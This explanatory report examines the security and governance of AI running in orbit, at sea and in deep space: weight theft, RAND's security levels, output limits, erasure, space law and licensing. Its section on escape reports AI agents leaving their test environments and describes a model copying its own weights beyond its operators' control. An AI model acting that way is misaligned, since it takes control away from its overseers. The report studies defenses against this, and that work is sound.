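On December 15, 2016, the US Navy survey ship *Bowditch* was trying to recover two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines when a Chinese navy ship sent out a small boat and took one. The incident happened within 500 yards, and the Chinese crew ignored radio demands to return the glider, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. Reuters' *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016) called it the first incident of its kind in recent memory.

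American officials described the glider as unclassified and said it measured salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound. Shephard Media's *China seizes, returns USN glider* identifies it as a Slocum, a commercial model. China returned it on December 19, near the site of the seizure. DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) announced the return and said the United States would keep investigating. The statement did not report that any data had been lost or copied, and none of these accounts mentions an AI model on board.

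The glider had just finished a survey, so its memory probably held the results. Four days would have been plenty of time to copy them, and copying doesn't always leave a trace. If a vehicle carrying a valuable model came back after four days in someone else's possession, its owner would have to assume the model had been copied.

### Harder to steal from, easier to destroy

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) concludes that putting data centers in orbit would make them "substantially harder to exfiltrate data from" but also easier targets for destruction. Exfiltration is the unauthorized removal of data or weights. On Earth, employees and intruders who can get at the machines are among the hardest threats to stop. An orbital data center has no staff on site, no USB ports and no maintenance visits. Designers could also leave out docking ports and removable storage,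 so that a hostile spacecraft alongside would have nothing to connect to.

The same satellites are visible and hard to defend. Shooting them down one by one would cost more than replacing them, since an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars and a replacement satellite only a few million. But a reckless attacker could disable many at once by spreading debris through an orbit. Forethought therefore considers orbit better suited to model weights, for which theft is the main worry, than to services that must never go down.

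It also warns that the ground segment "remains the weak link". Uplink stations, mission control and the factories that build the satellites face the same attacks as any data center on Earth. In 2022, attackers disabled thousands of Viasat satellite modems across Europe through a weakness on the ground. Forethought suggests launching satellites without weights, uploading the weights over an encrypted link, and never sending them back down.

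This reasoning is sound for the copy in orbit, but a company that trains a model on Earth probably keeps a copy of the weights there too, and a thief can choose the easier target. Training in orbit would avoid this, but Forethought doubts that links between satellites will soon be fast enough to train the largest models.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop.

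| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic control over who has access |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Encryption keys held in a dedicated system |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without freely copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A hardware limit on outgoing data |
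| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of stored weights from outside networks |

An orbital data center does not reach any of these levels just by being in orbit. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. A satellite that nobody can physically reach could still fail SL2 if its control center allowed weak passwords.

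In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can already use proven technology to bring data centers that only run trained models up to SL5, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A distant probe has little connectivity and no visitors anyway, but fixed software would be a much bigger sacrifice, because operators who can't visit a machine need updates to correct it.

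### How long a copy takes

A slow link is a barrier to theft. The table shows how long it would take to send three models over five links, if each link ran continuously and carried nothing else. The largest is 1 terabyte, a size some leading models had reached by 2024. The laser rates are Forethought's range for today's commercial links between satellites.

| Link | Vision model, 10 MB | Language model, 4 GB | Frontier model, 1 TB |
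|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea sound, 125 bits/s | 7 days | 8 years | 2,000 years |
| Deep-space probe, 2,000 bits/s | 11 hours | 185 days | 127 years |
| Dome A station, 128,000 bits/s | 10 minutes | 3 days | 2 years |
| Slower laser, 1 billion bits/s | 0.08 seconds | 32 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Faster laser, 100 billion bits/s | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 80 seconds |

With 12 hours of contact a week, the probe would need almost 1,800 years to send the largest model, and its operators would soon notice that their science data had stopped. The real margin of safety is smaller, because a thief may be able to use a rounded or partial copy. RAND advises owners to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the stored file.

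Owners of faster links can create a similar barrier by limiting how much data leaves the computer that holds the weights. One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending out a terabyte would take 285 years, the 4-gigabyte model 417 days, and the vision model 25 hours, so the limit does little to protect small models. Over a week it would allow out 67 megabytes, six times as much as the probe can send in its 12 hours of contact.

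For SL4, RAND suggests that hardware limit all outgoing data each year to about 5 percent of the size of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues favor hardware limits because such limits work even if nobody detects the theft. They add that the method depends on the model being much larger than the output it needs to send.

That assumption could be a problem for an orbital data center. For a 1-terabyte model, 5 percent a year averages about 12,700 bits per second. At 6 bytes a word, this is enough for about 260 words a second, or about 65 people each reading four words a second. Such a limit would be far less of a problem for a satellite that searches its own photographs for ships and reports only their positions than for one that answers questions for the public. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered these limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would obstruct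 legitimate work without stopping theft.

NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, describes laser links as safer than radio because the satellites can detect an interruption of the narrow beam at once and shut the link off. But this doesn't stop someone who already controls a computer on board, and the speed of a laser link would help them steal a model. At the faster laser rate, the largest model could reach another satellite in 80 seconds, before people on the ground had read the first alarm. The limit on transfers therefore has to be automatic and cover links between satellites as well as links to the ground.

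NSDPI also notes that a constellation can split sensitive data among its satellites, so a thief who breaks into one gets only part of the data. However, each added satellite is another possible way in.

### Escape by the AI itself

An AI could also try to copy its own weights to a computer outside its operators' control. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents left their test environments. An agent can do this without copying its weights, which would also require access to the weights, a fast enough link and another computer able to run them.

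Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might escape as a kind of insider threat. They expect defenses against foreign states to cover much of the risk, and their first draft contains no measures specifically for it. Forethought's main argument for putting data centers in orbit is weaker against this threat, because an orbital data center has no employees on site but still contains the AI.

Distance still helps prevent theft or escape when the link is slow. A large model on a deep-space probe would have no practical way to send itself to Earth. But in an orbital data center, neighboring satellites may have both fast links and computers powerful enough to run the model, so the operators have to add safeguards to keep it from being copied to those satellites.

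The software that runs a model has to read its weights, but the agent doesn't, so engineers can keep that software separate from the agent's tools. For its highest security level, RAND describes a protected processor that holds the weights and can't output them. On a satellite, the spacecraft bus could also control the radio and lasers and enforce the limit on outgoing data, which the AI computer would be unable to change. These barriers would work the same way against a human intruder, and they don't depend on predicting whether a model would try to escape.

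### Protecting the weights on board

Encrypting the stored weights makes a stolen memory chip useless to anyone without the key. In a data center on Earth, the owner can keep the key on a separate, guarded machine. A probe that has to restart by itself behind Mars must carry its key, and so must an undersea vehicle. Someone who captures the vehicle then has both the weights and the key, unless the hardware prevents them from extracting the key.

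The computer also has to decrypt the weights to use them. RAND recommends confidential computing, which decrypts and uses them in a sealed-off part of the processor that the rest of the computer can't read. But Thiergart and colleagues report that the makers of commercial AI chips don't design these features to withstand physical attacks. This weakness matters most at sea, where a captor can take the vehicle to a laboratory.

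Owners can also avoid the problem by sending a model that is not worth stealing. A 10-megabyte cloud detector, for example, is useful only for detecting clouds. Small models are the easiest to copy, so this works only if the model's abilities are narrow as well. A stolen copy of a public model would also give a thief nothing new. *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026) describes a planned constellation of 50 satellites that would let customers choose among open-source models. The satellites' operators would still have to prevent anyone from altering the models.

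### Erasure and recovery

The last resort is to erase the model before someone else can get it. If the weights are stored only in encrypted form, the machine can do this almost instantly by destroying every copy of the key, which is typically just 32 bytes long. It must also erase any decrypted weights from working memory and any spare copy of the model in the fallback software image, which a thief could otherwise take.

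Erasure conflicts with the usual practice of keeping a way to recover. Suppose a probe destroys its model's key after 30 days without a command, in case someone has taken control of it. If a broken antenna on Earth caused the silence, the operators regain contact with a healthy probe that can no longer use its model. If they kept a copy of the key, they can resend it in less than a second. But RAND's strictest level rules out any way of retrieving a lost key, so operators who follow it would have to upload the whole model, which could take years.

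An erasure meant to protect the model should always leave the keys for authenticating commands and the simple backup controller intact, because operators could lose the craft without them.

How readily a machine should erase its model depends on how likely it is to be captured and how easily the model can be reloaded. Automatic erasure makes the most sense for a vehicle in open water, where capture is most likely and the crew can reload the model once the vehicle is back on their ship. It is least useful on a deep-space probe, because nobody can capture the probe and a false alarm could waste years of work. In low orbit, where capture is unlikely but reloading is fairly quick, operators can usually wait and order the erasure themselves.

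## Who must supervise, and under what law

Operators make most decisions about a distant machine themselves, but Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out. The treaty also requires companies to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. On Earth, a government is not automatically responsible to other countries for what a private firm does. More than 110 countries have joined the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia.

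Under Article VIII, the state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it in space. An American-registered satellite passing over Brazil stays under American jurisdiction, and Brazil gains none. The registering state's law can therefore apply to orbital data centers, even though JURIST's article on them describes a "legal vacuum." National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) presents a hypothetical in which China and Russia assert their laws over a data center satellite as it passes overhead. The treaty would not support them, because Article II rules out claims of sovereignty in space.

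Jurisdiction gives a state the power to make rules, but the state still has to use that power. SpaceX argues in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the main US law on environmental review does not apply to operations solely in space. On that reading, an American satellite can be under American jurisdiction without being subject to a particular American law.

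In Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, "control" in the phrase "jurisdiction and control" means legal authority, not a working radio link. The satellite Galaxy 15 did not respond to commands for more than eight months, but the US government retained its authority over the operator throughout.

### Supervising a craft that cannot answer

The treaty does not define "continuing supervision". Most governments treat it as supervision of the company. The state issues a license with conditions, collects reports, and can fine the company or withdraw its license for breaking the rules. On this reading, it hardly matters whether the craft is in contact, because the people under supervision are on Earth.

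On a stricter reading, which gives more weight to the word "continuing", nobody is supervising the activity if nobody can see what a craft is doing or stop it, even if the company files regular reports. The law firm Taylor Wessing makes the related argument that a state that cannot meaningfully supervise an opaque AI system is less able to prevent the kind of fault that could make the state liable.

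AstroForge's planned asteroid mission, which is supposed to need no commands after it separates from its rocket, is a hard case for both readings. If the treaty required a constant ability to intervene, the United States would have broken it when the company's previous craft went silent in 2025, as would every state whose companies have lost contact with a satellite. Governments don't accept that. But if supervising the company were always enough, a state could license a craft with no receiver and meet its duty by reading reports from a company that had no new information about the craft.

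It makes more sense to judge supervision partly by what the state checks before launch. A regulator can't supervise a craft while it is out of contact, but it can find out beforehand how the craft will behave. It could ask how long the AI may run without renewed permission, what takes over if the AI stops, and whether the craft can still receive commands. This approach would let a Mars orbiter work through two weeks of solar conjunction and give a regulator grounds to refuse a craft that nobody could ever correct.

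A large fleet can be as hard to supervise as a distant one. Spending one hour a year on each satellite in a constellation of a million would take about 550 full-time officials. A regulator of a fleet that size has to review the design and the company's procedures, then look closely at the satellites that fail.

### The Starmind license

On November 25, 2026, the FCC, the US communications regulator, conditionally approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for up to a million computing satellites. It was the first American authorization for a constellation of orbital data centers. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) quotes the order's label, "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part — with conditions". SpaceX had asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, but the FCC approved only those between 500 and 1,002 kilometers.

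*FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deployment deadlines. The last column below shows the minimum average pace SpaceX would need to meet each one.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 137 a day |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 365 a day |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 a day |

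SpaceX now has a little over 11,000 satellites in orbit. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats* reports that the authorization does not specify whether the company must launch all one million satellites. The deadlines probably limit how many satellites SpaceX may operate, since the FCC has usually capped a license at the number already operating when a company misses a milestone. The 15-year license term starts only when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

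Published accounts of the order describe conditions on radio, orbits, deployment and reporting. They mention no conditions on the AI the satellites will run, who must oversee it, or how anyone would shut it down. This is not very surprising, since the FCC mainly manages the radio spectrum. Smith reports that the FCC also treated effects on the environment and astronomy as outside its jurisdiction.

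Some of the conditions still affect control. The satellites will communicate mainly by laser and may use radio only for backup and emergency telemetry and commands. SpaceX must accept interference from other operators on those radio frequencies, and it must stop transmitting at once if it causes documented harmful interference. It therefore has the weakest legal claim to a clear channel on the link it would need if a satellite's laser failed. SpaceX proposed those terms itself, so it presumably considers the risk small.

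The company must also report every January and July on how many satellites it has deployed, how many it has removed from operation, and how many communicated with Earth. These figures could help officials notice if more satellites were going silent. But if only direct radio contact counts as communicating, a working satellite that sends everything by laser through neighboring satellites would be counted as silent.

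CircleID reports that the FCC deferred SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites by means other than letting them burn up in the atmosphere. The question will matter for decades, because a dead satellite at 1,000 kilometers can stay in orbit for centuries. SpaceX says it has only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation. At that rate, a full constellation would add 50 a year. The true number could well be higher, since most of SpaceX's satellites so far have flown low enough that dead ones fall out of orbit and are no longer counted.

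Other companies are waiting for similar licenses, and the FCC is making licensing quicker. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a July overhaul set "bright-line criteria" for applications the agency will presume acceptable. The overhaul also requires operators to share their satellites' location data to help others avoid collisions.

It is not clear which American agency would supervise the AI. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) describes a split system in which the FCC licenses radio use, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees launches, and several other bodies have smaller roles. Tokos wants a joint task force, mainly out of concern about competition and whether the technology will work. An executive order of August 2025 had already told the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorizing space activities that Article VI covers but existing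 rules do not clearly govern.

### When a weapon loses its link

US military policy is more specific about lost contact. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive distinguishes between two classes of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. If it is on an uncrewed craft and communications are degraded or lost, it must not select and attack new ones.
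- An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The directive does not require it to keep a link. It must finish an attack within the time and area its commanders intended, and otherwise break off or get further instructions from an operator.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It also requires a weapon that has lost its link to break off an attack, because the weapon can't get instructions. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before a vehicle dives and goes silent for a month. It therefore allows much more than a rule that a person must approve each attack. It covers only weapons, so it would not limit an unarmed undersea vehicle that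 maps the seabed or follows ships.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks recorded this agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's published account of the talks was more general and called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". Without a written agreement, nobody can tell whether a person who picks a target weeks before the attack counts as involved.

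### Ships with nobody on board

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, addresses lost contact in its code for autonomous cargo ships. Designers have to define an operational envelope, the conditions in which the ship can safely run in a given mode, and a fallback state, which the ship enters when it can't stay within that envelope. If the link to shore drops and the ship isn't approved to continue alone, it might slow down, hold its position or anchor.

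This resembles a spacecraft's safe mode, but a ship that stops in a busy channel could cause a collision. The right fallback therefore depends on where the ship is, as it does for an undersea vehicle.

Under the IMO's approach, every autonomous ship needs a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. This requirement is realistic for a cargo ship with satellite links but much less so for a vehicle under an ice shelf. The IMO's code for autonomous ships was not written for such vehicles, and the main convention on ship safety does not apply to warships. The IMO's timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one taking effect in January 2032.

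### The EU AI Act in orbit

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, organizations based there that use them, and foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. It applies wherever the computer is, so an American model running on an American satellite can fall under the Act once a customer in the EU uses its answers.

The duty of human oversight is narrower, covering only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing, border control and the safety of some critical infrastructure. Designers must make it possible for people to understand such a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely.

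| AI system in orbit | Does the Act apply? | Does the human-oversight duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| American satellite ranks job applicants for an employer in Paris | Yes, because the employer uses the output in the EU | Yes, because hiring is a high-risk use |
| French company's satellite sorts its own photographs by cloud cover | Yes, because the company is in the EU | No |
| American company's AI steers its own satellite, with no EU customers | Probably not | No |
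| European military satellite picks out ships for a navy | No, because purely military uses are exempt | No |

In the hiring case, the Act doesn't necessarily require anyone to be able to switch off the satellite. The employer can stop using the rankings, and the supplier can disconnect the service on the ground. The oversight duty applies to the decision about a person, so it can be met while the computer in orbit keeps running.

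The EU AI Act is weakest where AI controls the craft itself, because it does not list spacecraft control as a high-risk use. An orbital data center that serves Europeans might be an exception, since the high-risk list includes AI that protects the safety of critical digital infrastructure, and collision avoidance arguably does that. No court has ruled on this. The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

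### Is there a gap?

A National Law Review article argues that existing law does not settle who authorized an orbital AI to make decisions, who is liable when it causes harm, and who can check it. Parts of the argument are overstated. The article claims that after launch there is "no meaningful opportunity for course correction", but engineers have rewritten software on Voyager 1 from almost a light-day away. It also raises the possibility that a satellite might be out of contact for longer than the 72 hours that EU privacy law allows for reporting a data breach. Satellites in low orbit normally make contact far more often than that, and the 72 hours begin only when the company becomes aware of the breach.

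The article is right that people can't approve every decision. Its example is collision avoidance, which it describes as a matter of split-second choices. Operators often have hours or days of warning, so the bigger obstacle is volume. If each of a million satellites moved out of the way 20 times a year, people would have to approve 38 maneuvers a minute. They can instead approve the rule the satellites follow, but that leaves open who checks the rule.

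Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object must pay for damage the object causes on the Earth's surface, even if no one was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. But after a collision in space, the victim's state has to prove fault. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers this requirement nearly unworkable for AI, because nobody may be able to explain a neural network's decision, and the operator can argue that the decision was unforeseeable.

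That objection is serious, but the fault could lie in the company's conduct rather than in the network. The convention covers the fault of the state and of the people for whom it is responsible. A claimant could try to show that the company launched an untested controller, ignored earlier near misses, or flew without a guard that other operators considered standard. A tamper-resistant onboard log would help to prove this. But engineers have few agreed standards for AI on spacecraft, so a court would have little to compare the company's conduct with.

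The convention also covers damage such as injury and broken property. It would be hard to use against an orbital AI that gave dangerous medical advice or broke into a bank's computers, since the satellite itself would not have hit anything. Victims would have to sue the company on Earth under ordinary national law, as they would if the same model ran in Virginia.

Being in orbit makes the most difference to inspection. Under the Antarctic Treaty, the main member states may inspect one another's stations at any time, but inspectors cannot board a satellite. National Law Review suggests remote attestation and certification before launch. In remote attestation, a protected chip calculates a fingerprint of the computer's loaded software and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. An inspector on Earth compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. A match is good evidence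 of which model is running, but it is no evidence that the model behaves well.

People who think licensing and liability are enough have a strong point about responsibility, because there is a company with offices, a state that must supervise it, and a court that can hear a claim. SpaceX similarly argues that an FCC environmental review would be redundant because other agencies already evaluate its launches. That argument doesn't apply to AI, because none of the agencies SpaceX names reviews what the satellites' computers will do or whether anyone can stop them.

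The gap is therefore mostly in what the licenses require. A regulator with the right powers could require a power controller that the AI can't change, time-limited permission to run, and regular counts of satellites that no longer obey commands. These conditions would add little weight or cost to a new design, but they would be much harder to meet after launch because most depend on hardware.

One country's conditions would not bind every operator. Of nine companies on a list of planned orbital data centers kept by the Secure World Foundation, a space policy nonprofit, Smith counts five as American. SpaceX refers to operators that "choose to license overseas". Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with lighter rules, and satellite companies could do the same. A proposal in National Law Review would make this harder by tying jurisdiction to the place where a company is incorporated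 and mainly operates, though a company can move its headquarters.
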